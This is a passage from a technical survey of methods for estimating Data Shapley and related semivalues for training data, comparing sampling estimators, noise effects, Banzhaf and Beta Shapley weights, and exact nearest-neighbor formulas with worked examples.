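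5. Go back to step 3 until the order ends, then to step 2 for another pass. Stop when the values have settled.

Once the current score comes within the tolerance, the algorithm stops updating it, so every later example in that order gets a contribution of zero. Ghorbani and Zou base the tolerance on a bootstrap, which resamples the validation examples many times and measures how much the model's score varies. For a model with 90% accuracy on 1,000 validation examples, the standard deviation is about 0.0095, so a tolerance near 0.01 would be natural.

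Truncation introduces a bias that sampling more orders cannot remove. In each pass, the true contributions of the skipped examples add up to v(all) minus the score at which the pass stopped. The truncation rule keeps this sum below the tolerance but doesn't limit the individual contributions. Suppose accuracy has reached 0.90, which equals v(all), with two examples left. The next one would raise accuracy to 0.93, and the last one, which is mislabeled, would bring it back to 0.90. Their true contributions are 0.03 and −0.03, but both examples get zero for that pass. In a dataset with many label errors, good and bad examples could cancel out like this in most passes, which would pull their values closer together and make the errors harder to find.

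Ghorbani and Zou tested the method on logistic regression with synthetic sets of 4 to 14 examples and found Pearson correlations between 0.984 and 0.995 with the exact values. Sets that small have hardly any late positions to skip, so the result is weak evidence about truncation on thousands of examples. A more informative experiment used synthetic sets of 100 and 1,000 examples. They trained models for only the first quarter of each order, whatever the score, and set the remaining marginal contributions to zero. The rank correlation with untruncated values was about 0.8. This skips three quarters of the training runs. Because the skipped subsets are the largest, it saves about 94% of the training time if that time is proportional to the amount of data.

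Other versions of the rule use a ratio, such as the one Lin and colleagues describe, which stops when a subset reaches, say, 90% of the full score. They found that truncation saved evaluations in most cases but did little when few subsets reached the threshold. In fine-tuning, a ratio can instead stop passes too early. If the pretrained network already has 85% accuracy and fine-tuning on all the data brings it to 90%, the threshold is 81%, so every pass ends before the first example and every value is zero. A fixed tolerance avoids this as long as it is well below the total gain.

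### Group testing

In permutation sampling, each trained model helps value at most two examples, the last one added to its subset and the next one to join. Jia and colleagues tried to use each model to value more examples by borrowing from group testing, where a laboratory pools many samples into one test to find the few defective ones.

Their method estimates differences between values. It first draws a subset size k, with probability proportional to 1/k + 1/(n − k), which favors very small and very large subsets. It then draws a random subset of that size, trains a model on it and records the score. For any pair of examples i and j, the score counts as positive if the subset contains i but not j, as negative if it contains j but not i, and as zero otherwise. The average of these numbers over all the sampled subsets, multiplied by

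Z = 2 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n − 1))

has an expected value of exactly φ(i) − φ(j). Together with the total gain, the differences determine the values.

Like permutation sampling, group testing assumes only that the score has a limited range. Jia and colleagues measure error as the square root of the sum of the squared errors of all n values. To keep this error below a fixed level, permutation sampling needs on the order of n² log n evaluations, and group testing needs on the order of n(log n)². For 500 examples, permutation sampling needs about 80 times as many evaluations, ignoring constants. They timed both methods on a logistic regression that tells dogs from fish, using 900 images and duplicating them to make larger sets. Group testing was faster by several orders of magnitude on the larger sets. They didn't compare the accuracy of the two methods with equal computing.

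Wang and Jia (2023), in *A Note on "Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value"*, prove that the guarantee holds with about an eighth of the evaluations in the original formula. They also add a dummy example, a null player whose value is zero. The difference in value between an example and the dummy is then the example's own value, so the method needs only n differences instead of n(n − 1)/2. This saves another factor of two, but the number of evaluations still grows with n at the same rate.

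In their note, Wang and Jia also cite several studies, including their own test of the improved version, that found no clear gain in accuracy over permutation sampling. They give two reasons. A subset helps to compare two examples only if it contains exactly one of them, which happens with probability 2/Z. For 500 examples this is about 15%, so about 85% of the trained models contribute nothing to a given comparison. Permutation sampling also measures marginal contributions directly, and these vary much less than the scores of whole subsets.

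As a rough example, suppose scores are around 0.8 and marginal contributions have a standard deviation of 0.04. For 500 examples Z is 13.6, so group testing averages numbers that are either 0 or about ±11, with a standard deviation of about 4.2. After 250,000 trainings, the standard error of a value is 4.2/500, or 0.008. With the same number of trainings, permutation sampling covers 500 orders and has a standard error of 0.04/√500, or 0.002. Group testing would be more accurate only with a training set of many thousands, and perhaps not even then, since marginal contributions probably vary less in larger sets.

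*Adalina* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) reduces this noise by subtracting from v a second function whose Shapley values are all zero. This leaves the examples' values unchanged but makes the numbers being averaged smaller. Subtracting 0.8 from every score is a simple case. Adalina chooses the function as it samples. It also has a better guarantee, because it treats the n errors as one vector instead of using the union bound, which removes a factor of log n. For 500 examples, the guarantee requires about 1.3 million trainings to get a root-mean-square error of 0.01 with 95% probability. That is far below 99 million, but it covers only the average error, not the error in each value. At one minute per training, it would still take about 930 GPU-days, and the error would be five times the typical value.

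Jia and colleagues also proposed a method that saves more computation but relies on more assumptions. It assumes that only a few examples have values far from the average and that adding data never lowers the score. The method estimates a small number of random combinations of the values, then finds the set of values that fits those estimates with the fewest large deviations from the average. On 1,000 handwritten digits, it needed significantly fewer trainings than ordinary permutation sampling for the same error, though the advantage shrank as the number of samples grew. The assumption that adding data never lowers the score fails when some labels are wrong, which is when many people want data values.

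### Stratified sampling

Using random orders is inefficient because it samples every position equally often, while most of the variation comes from the early positions. In 150 random orders of 100 examples, a given example comes first 1.5 times on average and has a 22% chance of never coming first. If its largest contributions occur in early positions, the estimate depends heavily on how often it happens to land there.

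Wu, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Variance reduced Shapley value estimation for trustworthy data valuation*, remove this source of randomness by fixing how many samples come from each subset size. For each example, they group the marginal contributions into n strata by the size of the subset the example joins, estimate the average in each stratum, and average the n results. For a fixed total number of samples, the variance is lowest when each stratum's share is proportional to the standard deviation within it. Nobody knows these standard deviations in advance, so Wu and colleagues assume that they shrink as the subset grows and give subsets of size k a share proportional to 1/(k + 1). Theory supports this rate for many common learning algorithms. After experiments with other rates, they recommend a share proportional to k + 1 raised to a power between −1 and −1/2.

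In tests on nine tabular datasets, with 100 training examples, logistic regression and 150 samples per example, the stratified method's estimates had a variance 22 to 43 times lower than those from permutation sampling. The gain per model trained is about half that. Permutation sampling trains 15,000 models for 150 orders of 100 examples, while the stratified method trains 30,000, because each sample requires two models, with and without one example, and helps to value only that example. The 1/(k + 1) rule also gave the lowest variance on the largest dataset, 2,000 clothing images.

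Their theoretical guarantee doesn't reflect this improvement. To reach a given error with 500 examples, their formula requires about 200 times as many samples as their formula for permutation sampling. Both formulas only give a number of samples that is certain to be enough, so comparing them is weak evidence about which method works better.

*Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions* (2023) introduces SVARM, which combines strata with separate averages for the scores of subsets with and without an example, so that one trained model can serve many examples. If the variance within each stratum stays below a constant, its error limit grows only logarithmically with n, whereas earlier limits grew linearly. However, SVARM had a larger error than permutation sampling on six of the eight problems in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, where Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues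 (2026) compared eleven estimators. The problems had 14 to 101 players, and each estimator was allowed about 100 evaluations per player.

### Pairing each order with its reverse

Another simple change is to follow every random order with the same order reversed. An example that came early then comes late, so a large contribution tends to be averaged with a small one. In the email game, the pair A, B, C and C, B, A gives email A an average contribution of 0.1. So does the pair A, C, B and B, C, A, while the pair B, A, C and C, A, B gives 0.15. All three averages are fairly close to the true value of 0.117, although A's contributions in single orders range from 0 to 0.3. For the same number of trainings, using pairs instead of independent orders makes the variance of A's estimate 13 times lower but only halves the variance of C's.

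Pairing each order with its reverse works well here because it handles effects between two examples exactly. The overlap between A and B lowers the contribution of whichever comes later, so over the two orders each bears half of it, as in the Shapley value. The remaining error comes from an effect that needs all three emails. This effect is always counted in the last email's contribution, so over an order and its reverse, the two emails at the ends share it and the middle one gets none. *Shapley Values* (2025) discusses the general rule that pairing is exact when the utility function has no interactions among more than two players.

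*Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (2026), which divides a simulated climate response among 14 factors, shows that pairing an order with its reverse lowers the variance of a factor's estimate exactly when the factor's contributions in the two orders have a negative covariance. If the covariance is positive, pairing can raise the variance. The covariance could be positive for a training example that helps only in the middle of an order, once a few others are present but before the model has learned everything.

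Methods that sample subsets instead of orders can similarly pair each subset with its complement, the examples left out. Fumagalli and colleagues explain that any utility function is the sum of an even part, which has the same score for a subset and its complement, and an odd part, which has opposite scores for the two. Pairing helps because it removes the even part, which has no effect on Shapley values. Li and colleagues prove that pairing reduces the average error when the product of the two scores is positive on average, which always holds for accuracy.

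Fumagalli and colleagues built an estimator, OddSHAP, on this result. It fits a model to the sampled scores using only odd terms, then calculates the fitted model's Shapley values. In their benchmark, its mean squared error was 9 to 80 times lower than that of permutation sampling on seven of the eight problems, and about 10,000 times lower on the eighth. The problems involved measuring how much each input feature contributed to a prediction, where an evaluation is fast and requires no retraining. Individual training examples have much smaller effects, and the score often has a random component. At the same 100 evaluations per player, valuing 500 examples would take 50,000 trainings, or about 35 GPU-days at one minute each, so the method would be practical if its accuracy carried over.

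### Learning to predict the values

Amortized estimation trains a network to predict Data Shapley values. Training takes a lot of computing, but it happens once, and each later value takes very little. *Fast-DataShapley* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to a service that pays data suppliers for every prediction. For each test example, the utility of S is the probability that a model trained on S gives to the predicted label, so each test example has its own set of values.

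Their predictor, called the explainer, takes a test example and its label and outputs one value for each training example. It learns without ever seeing true values, because the Shapley values are also the solution of a weighted least-squares problem. Suppose that one tries to predict v(S) − v(∅) for every subset by adding up one number for each member of S, with the numbers constrained to sum to the total gain. The numbers with the smallest squared error are the Shapley values, provided a subset of size s has a weight proportional to

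1 / [(number of subsets of size s) × s × (n − s)]

The explainer trains on randomly drawn subsets and test examples to minimize its squared error. The method assumes that the explainer generalizes to new test examples. It also assumes that the training set stays fixed, because the network has one output for each training example and label.

Sun and colleagues tested the explainer separately on 100 training images of handwritten digits and 100 small training photographs, using a small neural network as the model. On the digits, training the explainer took 2,353 seconds, while truncated Monte Carlo took 15,731 and group testing took 9,609. On the photographs, the times were 4,324, 33,228 and 20,952 seconds. Two shortcuts, stopping each model's training early and grouping the examples, cut the explainer's time to a few minutes. Sun and colleagues stopped at 100 images because, they say, the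 computation needed to train the explainer grows exponentially with the size of the training set.

The evidence on the quality of the explainer's values is weaker. Sun and colleagues removed the highest-valued training images and measured how much the loss on a test image rose. With 10% of the digits removed, the loss was 4.0 with the explainer's values and 0.5 with those from truncated Monte Carlo. However, they calculated the truncated Monte Carlo values from accuracy on the whole test set, while the explainer produced separate values for each test image. This gives the explainer a large advantage, whether or not its estimates are closer to the true Shapley values. There is also no comparison with exact values.

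The comparison also somewhat overstates how much computation the explainer saves. An analyst can store the models trained during permutation sampling and run them on each new test example, so this method does not need the retraining for every example that Sun and colleagues argue earlier methods require. The explainer avoids storing and running thousands of models, which matters for a service that answers many requests, but it does not avoid training them.

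### Deciding when to stop

In practice, people rarely use the theoretical counts. Ghorbani and Zou run their algorithm until the averages settle. Lin and colleagues compare the current estimates with those from each of the previous five passes and stop when the average relative change is below 5%.

A rule like this can stop much too early. After t orders, one more order changes a running average by only 1/t of the gap between the new contribution and the average, so the estimates can change very little while still being far from the truth. Suppose the contributions have a standard deviation 20 times the value, such as 0.04 for a value of 0.002. By a rough calculation, the average change falls below 5% after about 540 orders, when the standard error is still 86% of the value. The same problem affects comparisons that use such a rule to decide when each method has finished, including Lin and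 colleagues' own, though it helps that they report each method's error alongside its running time.

A confidence interval is more informative. The usual 95% interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 × s/√m, where s is the standard deviation of the example's m sampled contributions. Computing it requires no extra training. Maleki and colleagues object that it relies on the central limit theorem, which holds only as the number of samples goes to infinity, and that the error for a finite sample is unknown without knowing how the contributions are distributed. The interval can fail for some training examples. If an example adds 0.3 when it comes first and nothing otherwise, its value in a set of 500 is 0.0006. In 500 random orders, it has a 37% chance of never coming first, which would make both the estimate and the width of the interval zero.

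Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval that is valid for any number of samples, but after 500 orders with r = 1 its half-width is 0.12, far too wide for values around 0.002. The normal interval is probably the better choice for most examples, though rare large contributions can make it too narrow. When 500 examples each have a 95% interval, about 25 of the intervals will miss the true value even if everything works as intended. Someone who needs all of them to hold at once can replace 1.96 with about 3.9.

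The formula also needs adjusting for the sampling methods that use less computation. With reversed orders, the two contributions in a pair are not independent, so the analyst should treat the average of each pair as one observation. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement* (2026) develops bootstrap methods for estimating the variance when sampling never repeats a subset. With truncated Monte Carlo, the interval is for the truncated value and does not account for the bias from truncation.

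The most direct check on the estimates is to repeat the whole calculation, though this takes a lot of computation. Wu and colleagues did this for 20 clothing images, using a naive Bayes classifier (a simple statistical model) that takes very little computation to train. They estimated the values 50 times, using 1,000 orders each time. The results varied so much relative to the values themselves that Wu and colleagues considered them unfit for setting prices. A faster check is to split the orders into two halves, estimate the values from each, and compare the rankings. If the two rankings put different examples at the bottom, the full sample is probably too small to decide which ones to delete.

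## Noise in the values and other ways to weight subset sizes

Sampling more orders reduces sampling error, but the scores themselves can also be random. Training a neural network twice on the same subset S can give two different values of v(S) if the runs use different seeds, the numbers that fix the random starting parameters and batch order. Even training one model on each of the 2ⁿ subsets, which covers every possible order, would give different data values if the whole calculation were repeated with other seeds.

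In the email game, suppose the seed shifts each of the eight scores independently, with a standard deviation of σ. The Data Shapley value of email A then has a standard deviation of 0.75σ, compared with 1.41σ for its leave-one-out value, which depends on just two scores. In *Data Banzhaf*, Wang and Jia (2022) propose defining v(S) as the expected score over all seeds, so that the values don't depend on any particular seed. Estimating that expectation accurately requires training on each subset several times. Permutation sampling with a fresh seed for every training also converges to these values, but slowly.

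### Contributions shrink faster than the noise

It is slow because an example adds less and less as the training set grows. Covert, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for the Value of Individual Data Points in Machine Learning*, measured how fast this happens. They took 1,000 film reviews, trained logistic regressions on random subsets of 100 to 1,000 reviews, and averaged 1,000 marginal contributions for each review at each of ten sizes. The average contribution to a subset of size k closely followed

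c / k^α

where c and α differ from one review to another, and α was often between 1 and 1.5. With three datasets and three kinds of model, this formula explained 93% to 99% of the variance in the average contributions. The fit was worse for some reviews with contributions near zero, which Covert and colleagues attribute partly to noise.

Seed noise need not shrink at the same rate. Suppose an example adds one percentage point of accuracy to a subset of 10, α = 1, and scores at every subset size vary across seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The contribution measured from one pair of models, one trained with the example and one without, then has a standard deviation of 0.7 points.

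| Subset size | Average contribution | Pairs of models needed for a standard error equal to the contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 point | 1 |
| 100 | 0.1 points | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 points | 5,000 |

Data Shapley gives every subset size the same weight. In a training set of 2,000 examples, half of the weight is on subsets of 1,000 or more, where the difference between one model trained with a given example and one trained without it is almost entirely noise.

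Wang and Jia tested how much this matters on 2,000 images from CIFAR10, a standard dataset of small photographs, after giving a random 10% of them wrong labels. For each valuation method, they sampled 50,000 subsets and trained a small neural network on each subset with five different seeds. This gave five versions of every value that differed only in the seed. The average Spearman correlation between the rankings was 0.038 for Data Shapley and 0.001 for leave-one-out, so the rankings were almost unrelated, and deleting the lowest-ranked images would have removed a largely different set with each seed. The values of mislabeled and correctly labeled images also overlapped heavily.

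### Semivalues

One response is to give less weight to the subset sizes where noise dominates. Let cₖ(i) be the average marginal contribution of example i to all subsets of size k that leave it out. A semivalue is a weighted sum of these averages,

φ(i) = w₀c₀(i) + w₁c₁(i) + … + wₙ₋₁cₙ₋₁(i)

where the weights are not negative and add up to 1. The Shapley value sets every weight to 1/n. Leave-one-out puts all the weight on the largest size, n − 1.

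Two other semivalues have become common in data valuation. Kwon and Zou (2021) introduced Beta Shapley, a family with two parameters, α and β (this α is unrelated to the exponent above). Beta(1, 1) is the Shapley value. Raising α moves weight toward small subsets, and raising β moves it toward large ones, so Beta(1, β) approaches leave-one-out as β grows. Wang and Jia proposed Data Banzhaf, which uses the Banzhaf value. This value is one of the rules that resist copying, and it puts most of its weight on middle-sized subsets.

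In the email game, A and B each add an average of 0.2 to the empty set, 0.15 to subsets of one email and nothing to the other two emails together. C adds 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. The four rules combine these numbers as follows:

| Rule | w₀ | w₁ | w₂ | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(4, 1) | 0.667 | 0.267 | 0.067 | 0.173 | 0.173 | 0.133 | 0.480 |
| Shapley | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.117 | 0.117 | 0.167 | 0.400 |
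| Banzhaf | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.175 | 0.425 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

Only the Shapley values add up to the total gain of 0.4. The Banzhaf values add up to 0.425, so a buyer who paid contributors these amounts would pay more than the gain. Scaling every value by 0.4/0.425 would bring the total to 0.4, but the scaling factor depends on the utility function, so the scaled values no longer satisfy linearity.

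Changing the weights on subset sizes can change how examples rank. Multiplying every value by a constant changes only the total, which is why Kwon and Zou argue that efficiency is not essential in machine learning, but changing the weights is not the same as multiplying by a constant. Beta(4, 1) ranks A and B above C, and the other three rules rank C first. Covert and colleagues' formula shows how this can happen with larger datasets. If two examples contribute equally to subsets of 100, one with α = 1.5 and the other with α = 1, the first adds about three times as much as the second to a subset of 10 and about a third as much to a subset of 1,000, so which one is more valuable depends on the subset size.

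With more data, the rules put their weight on training sets of very different sizes. Each rule is equivalent to building a subset by flipping a coin for each of the other examples, with probability t of heads, and including those that come up heads. The Banzhaf value fixes t at 0.5. The Shapley value draws t uniformly between 0 and 1 before each subset, and Beta(16, 1) draws it from a distribution with mean 1/17. For 500 examples, about 95% of the Banzhaf weight is on subsets of 228 to 271 examples. Subsets smaller than a tenth of the data get almost none of the Banzhaf weight, 10% of the Shapley weight and about 80% of the Beta(16, 1) weight.

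### The case for small subsets

Kwon and Zou's argument for Beta Shapley concerns a different kind of noise, the variation in an example's average contribution when the other training examples are randomly redrawn from a larger population. Under some technical conditions, this variance rises with subset size, while the contribution usually falls. They also flipped 10% of the labels in sets of 200 examples and compared the average contributions of mislabeled and correctly labeled examples. The two groups differed clearly for small subsets, but their confidence bands overlapped for subsets larger than 150 on all four datasets shown.

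They tested the rules on 15 classification datasets with logistic regression and repeated each test 50 times. In the first test, they flipped 10% of the labels, divided the values into two clusters, and flagged every example below the lower cluster's center. In the second, they trained on a quarter of the data, choosing examples with probabilities proportional to their values and ignoring examples with negative values. The averages over the 15 datasets were:

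| Rule | F1 score for finding flipped labels | Accuracy when training on a quarter of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(16, 1) | 0.458 | 0.757 |
| Beta(4, 1) | 0.451 | 0.757 |
| Data Shapley | 0.411 | 0.749 |
| Beta(1, 4) | 0.259 | 0.612 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.178 | 0.564 |
| Random choice | not tested | 0.722 |

The gap between Data Shapley and leave-one-out is much larger than the gap between Beta(16, 1) and Data Shapley. A rule that measured only an example's contribution to a single other example was not best either, with an average F1 score of 0.442. Kwon and Zou explain that training often fails on so little data. Data Shapley did slightly better than the others when they deleted the lowest-valued examples one at a time from the full training set, which makes sense because large subsets are relevant to that task.

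The labels in these tests were mostly flipped at random, but Kwon and Zou also looked for real labeling errors in a collection of small photographs, using the ten most easily confused pairs of classes. Beta(16, 1) again did best, but its mean F1 score was only 0.225, so even the best rule detected these errors poorly. The main tests left out seed noise because they used logistic regression, which gives essentially the same model every time.

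### Reusing every model for every example

Data Banzhaf has a practical advantage, which is that one trained model can help to value every example. Wang and Jia's estimator works like this:

1. Build a subset by including each training example with probability 1/2, independently of the others. Train a model on it and record the score.
2. Repeat this for m subsets.
3. For each example i, take the average score of the subsets that contain i and subtract the average score of those that do not.

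In the email game, the four subsets that contain A have scores of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.9, which average 0.8. The four without A have scores of 0.5, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.9, which average 0.675. A's Banzhaf value is the difference, 0.125. The method works because the coin flips for the other examples do not depend on whether i is in the subset, so on average the two groups have the same mix of other examples and differ only in i. Wang and Jia prove that no way of drawing subsets makes such a simple difference of averages equal the Shapley value.

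Every trained model is used to estimate all n values, so the number of trainings that guarantees a given error for each value grows only with the logarithm of n. For 500 examples and a tolerance of 0.01 for every value with 95% probability, Hoeffding's inequality gave 99 million trainings for permutation sampling. The proof in Li and Yu's *Robust Data Valuation with Weighted Banzhaf Values*, a later paper, gives about 3.5 million for the Banzhaf value. That is still far too many to be practical, but the typical error is much smaller than the guaranteed bound. If the scores of random halves of the data vary with a standard deviation of one point, 250,000 trainings give a standard error of 0.004 points, compared with an error of 0.18 points for the same number of trainings in the earlier example with permutation sampling. Banzhaf values also tend to be smaller than Shapley values, because they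 leave out the large contributions to tiny subsets, so the improvement in ranking is less than these figures suggest.

The estimator probably explains much of the Banzhaf value's stability in the CIFAR10 test. Across the five seeds, its average Spearman correlation was 0.856, compared with 0.038 for Data Shapley. But 50,000 subsets make only 25 orders of 2,000 images, so each Shapley value was an average of 25 noisy contributions. Each Banzhaf value compared two averages of about 25,000 scores. By a rough calculation, seed noise alone made the Shapley estimates about 32 times as noisy as the Banzhaf estimates. Wang and Jia note that their results depend on the estimators as well as the rules. The comparison is still fair for a practitioner with a fixed budget, since the estimator is part of the method.

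### The safety margin

Wang and Jia also have a theoretical argument for the Banzhaf value that does not depend on any estimator. Call two examples distinguishable by τ if, at every subset size, adding the first gives an average score at least τ higher than adding the second. Now change the scores of the 2ⁿ subsets in any way, and measure the total change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The safety margin of a rule is the smallest total change that could reverse the order of some distinguishable pair. They prove that the margin is τ for leave-one-out and

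τ(n − 1) / √(Σ 1/C(n − 2, k))

for the Shapley value, where the sum runs over k from 0 to n − 2 and C(n − 2, k) is the number of subsets of size k among n − 2 examples. For the Banzhaf value it is τ × 2^(n/2 − 1), the largest of any semivalue.

| Training examples | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0τ | 1.4τ | 1.4τ |
| 10 | 1.0τ | 5.8τ | 16τ |
| 20 | 1.0τ | 13τ | 512τ |

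This is because the most damaging change is concentrated on the subsets with the most weight, and the Shapley value gives a few subsets much more weight than the others. If every score in a 20-example calculation has independent noise with standard deviation σ, the Shapley value has a standard deviation of 0.10σ, and 94% of its variance comes from four scores: those of the empty set, the example alone, the full set and the full set without the example. The Banzhaf value weights all subsets equally, and its standard deviation is 0.002σ.

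The Banzhaf margin guarantees less than its size suggests, for two reasons. First, total random noise also grows with the number of subsets. With 20 examples it is about 1,024σ, so the margin of 512τ guarantees a stable order only if σ is less than half of τ. Second, the two examples must differ by τ at subset sizes that include the largest, where their difference is exactly the difference between their leave-one-out values. That difference is often close to zero, and in Bai and Zhi's idealized model of redundant data it is zero. The theorem then guarantees nothing, although the Banzhaf ranking may still be stable in practice, since random noise rarely takes the most damaging form. Wang and Jia acknowledge that a worst-case guarantee may be too demanding when the source of the noise is known.

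### How well the Banzhaf value does in practice

Wang and Jia compared the rules by training small neural networks, whose results vary with the random seed, on 13 classification datasets. When they trained on all the data but gave higher-valued examples more weight, Data Banzhaf had the highest accuracy on 11 datasets, including one tie with Data Shapley. It never beat Data Shapley by more than 2.4 points.

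Detecting label errors was a harder test. The researchers flipped 10% of the labels and flagged the 10% of examples with the lowest values, so random flagging would have an F1 score of about 0.1. Data Banzhaf was best on only six of the 13 datasets, and its average score was 0.33, slightly below Data Shapley's 0.35. It averaged 0.19 against Data Shapley's 0.13 on the four larger datasets, and 0.39 against 0.44 on the nine smaller ones. The researchers' summary that Data Banzhaf performed best overall is stronger than these results support.

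The most important qualification came in 2023, when Li and Yu, in *Robust Data Valuation with Weighted Banzhaf Values*, replaced the fair coin with one that includes each example with any fixed probability w. The estimator still works, because the flips are still independent. They then modeled seed noise with a simple structure in which each example affects the noise in one way when it is present and another when it is absent. In this model, the most stable semivalue always uses a coin with a fixed probability, but not always 1/2. If a is the variance parameter for an absent example, b the one for a present example and c their covariance, the best probability is

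w = (a − c) / (a + b − 2c)

With a = 1.5, b = 0.5 and c = 0, larger subsets have less noisy scores, and w is 0.75. The fair coin is best when a = b.

Li and Yu then compared rankings across ten seeds on 20 datasets, with 400,000 trainings per estimate and 1,000 training examples in most cases. They tried 21 values of w. The best w ranged from 0 to 0.85, and the fair coin gave the most consistent ranking on only one dataset. Still, the ordinary Banzhaf value was much more consistent than Data Shapley on every dataset, with correlations of 0.56 to 0.97 against 0.00 to 0.33. The tables give only the w that turned out best on each dataset, so they overstate the consistency someone would get by picking w in advance. Li and Yu checked their formula for w with real seed noise only on sets of ten training examples, where it gave 0.53 for both datasets, close to a fair coin.

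A consistent ranking is not always a good one. On one dataset, the most consistent rule was w = 0, which measures only what each example adds to the empty set. Its correlation across seeds was 0.997, but w = 0.05 was better at finding flipped labels. On 13 of the 20 datasets, w = 0.05 found them best, which agrees with Kwon and Zou's finding that small subsets are best for this task. Li and Yu conclude that no semivalue is best in every setting. Changing the weights also does not solve a more basic problem. In *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved that when nothing is known about the utility function, Data Shapley, leave-one-out and Data Banzhaf values can be no better than guessing for comparing two datasets.

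### Weights and the choice of utility function

The weights also affect how much the ranking depends on the performance metric. Tamine and colleagues found a Kendall correlation of −0.47 between the Data Shapley rankings for accuracy and F1 on the credit dataset. The correlation was 0.87 for Data Banzhaf, while Beta(4, 1) was hardly better than Data Shapley, at −0.44. On a dataset of Titanic passengers, the correlation was −0.19 for Data Shapley and 0.94 for Data Banzhaf. The rankings for the two metrics agreed more under Data Banzhaf than under Data Shapley on seven of the eight datasets. The exception was Pol, where the correlation was 0.40 for Data Banzhaf and 0.67 for Data Shapley.

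Using middle-sized subsets makes rankings less sensitive to some arbitrary choices but not others. Diehl and Wilson varied the size below which a subset counts as too small to train on, up to a tenth of the data. In their credit dataset, this choice alone could change the Data Shapley payout of the median record by about five times the average payout. The Banzhaf ranking barely changed, as expected, since it puts almost no weight on such small subsets. But replacing mean squared error with its square root, or changing the relative cost of false positives, changed the Banzhaf ranking about as much as the Shapley ranking. Leave-one-out rankings don't change when the order of the scores is preserved, as it is when taking the square root, because each leave-one-out value compares a score with the same full-data score.

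### Noise in the validation inputs

Retraining with more seeds cannot correct for an unrepresentative or noisy validation set, because every model is scored on the same validation examples. Shen, Yang and Liu (2026) reported in *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts* that, for nearest-neighbor classifiers, noise in the validation inputs pushes data values toward zero. These classifiers label an input using the closest training examples, and their Shapley values can be calculated without training any models.

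They added random Gaussian noise to the input features of the validation examples and left the validation labels and the training data unchanged. They used a synthetic set of two-class points on a plane and six real datasets, covering speech sounds, text, credit card defaults and other subjects. On the synthetic and credit card data, more noise lowered the average value of a training example, reduced the spread of the values, and left fewer examples with positive values. If the classifier does worse on noisy inputs, efficiency requires a lower average, because the values must add up to a smaller gain. Part of the drop in the average therefore correctly reflects the harder task.

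The proposed explanation is that noise changes which training examples are closest to each validation example. Shen and colleagues separate two cases:

- Near the boundary between classes, a small shift can replace neighbors from one class with neighbors from the other. Positive and negative contributions then cancel, which pulls the values together.
- Far from the boundary, the prediction usually stays the same, but the credit is spread less sharply over the nearby training examples, and fewer of them end up with a positive total. In tests with two validation examples, the number of positive values fell by about 700 when neither was near the boundary, compared with about 500 and 300 in the other two cases.

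The correction sorts each validation example into one of the two groups by how mixed the labels of its five nearest training examples are, then averages each training example's values within each group. It stretches the averages in each group until their spread matches the spread without noise, combines the groups, and adds a constant so that the share of positive values also matches. On all seven datasets, the corrected values were much closer to the noise-free ones in spread and in the number of positive values.

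This is weak evidence that the correction recovers the right values, because the correction sets the share of positive values to the noise-free share by construction and adjusts the spread in much the same way. A better test would be whether individual examples return to their original ranks. The constant doesn't change the ranks, since it shifts every value equally. The correction also requires the values computed on clean validation data, and anyone who has those can use them instead. It might be useful if the clean values came from an earlier calculation and the training data had changed little since then.

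All of these experiments used five-nearest-neighbor classifiers. A neural network does not predict from a few nearest examples, so noise in the validation inputs could affect data values computed with one differently.

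## Replacing retraining with a cheaper model

Sampling limits how many subsets need a score, but each score still takes a training run. Several methods keep the average over orders but replace the developer's model with a surrogate that takes little computation to train or needs no training. Some surrogates allow exact values, but these are exact only for the surrogate and may not carry over to the developer's model.

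### One gradient step per example

Ordinary permutation sampling trains a new model each time an example joins. Gradient Shapley, which Ghorbani and Zou proposed alongside truncated Monte Carlo, trains only one model per order:

1. Draw a random order and start from random parameters, or from the pretrained ones in fine-tuning. Score this model on the validation set.
2. Take one gradient step on the next example alone and score the model again.
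3. Record the change in the score as that example's marginal contribution.
4. Continue to the end of the order, then repeat with new orders and average each example's contributions.

If ordinary training takes ten epochs, permutation sampling computes about 1.25 million gradients for one order of 500 examples, counting one per example per epoch in each training run. Gradient Shapley computes 500 for the same order. It still scores the model on the validation set after every step, which takes up most of the computation when the validation set is large.

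One pass is usually too little training, so Ghorbani and Zou searched for the settings that gave the best model after a single pass. These had larger step sizes than normal training. The method also measures an example's marginal contribution right after the model trains on it, whereas normal training mixes the example in with the others and returns to it several times. Later steps in normal training might undo part of the example's effect, so the contributions measured in a single pass may be larger and noisier than those of full training.

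In 2019 the agreement with truncated Monte Carlo depended on the model. On synthetic data, the correlation was 0.9 to 0.97 for logistic regression and 0.7 to 0.88 for a small neural network. It was lowest, at 0.62 for clothing and 0.57 for flowers, on two image datasets with planted label errors, where people would most want to use the values.

### Exact values for nearest neighbors

A K-nearest-neighbor classifier needs no training, because it labels a new input by a vote of the K closest training examples. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*, found an exact formula for the Data Shapley values of this classifier's training examples. Computing the values takes little more than sorting the examples.

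Take one validation example and number the training examples by their distance from it, so that 1 is the nearest and n the farthest. Let cᵢ be 1 if example i has the same label as the validation example and 0 if not. The score of a subset is

v(S) = (number of correct labels among the K nearest examples in S) / K

With K = 1, the score is 1 if the classifier is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Start with the farthest example. It gets a vote only if fewer than K examples came before it, because all the others are nearer. It is among the first K in a random order with probability K/n, and it then adds cₙ/K. Its value is therefore

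φ(n) = cₙ / n

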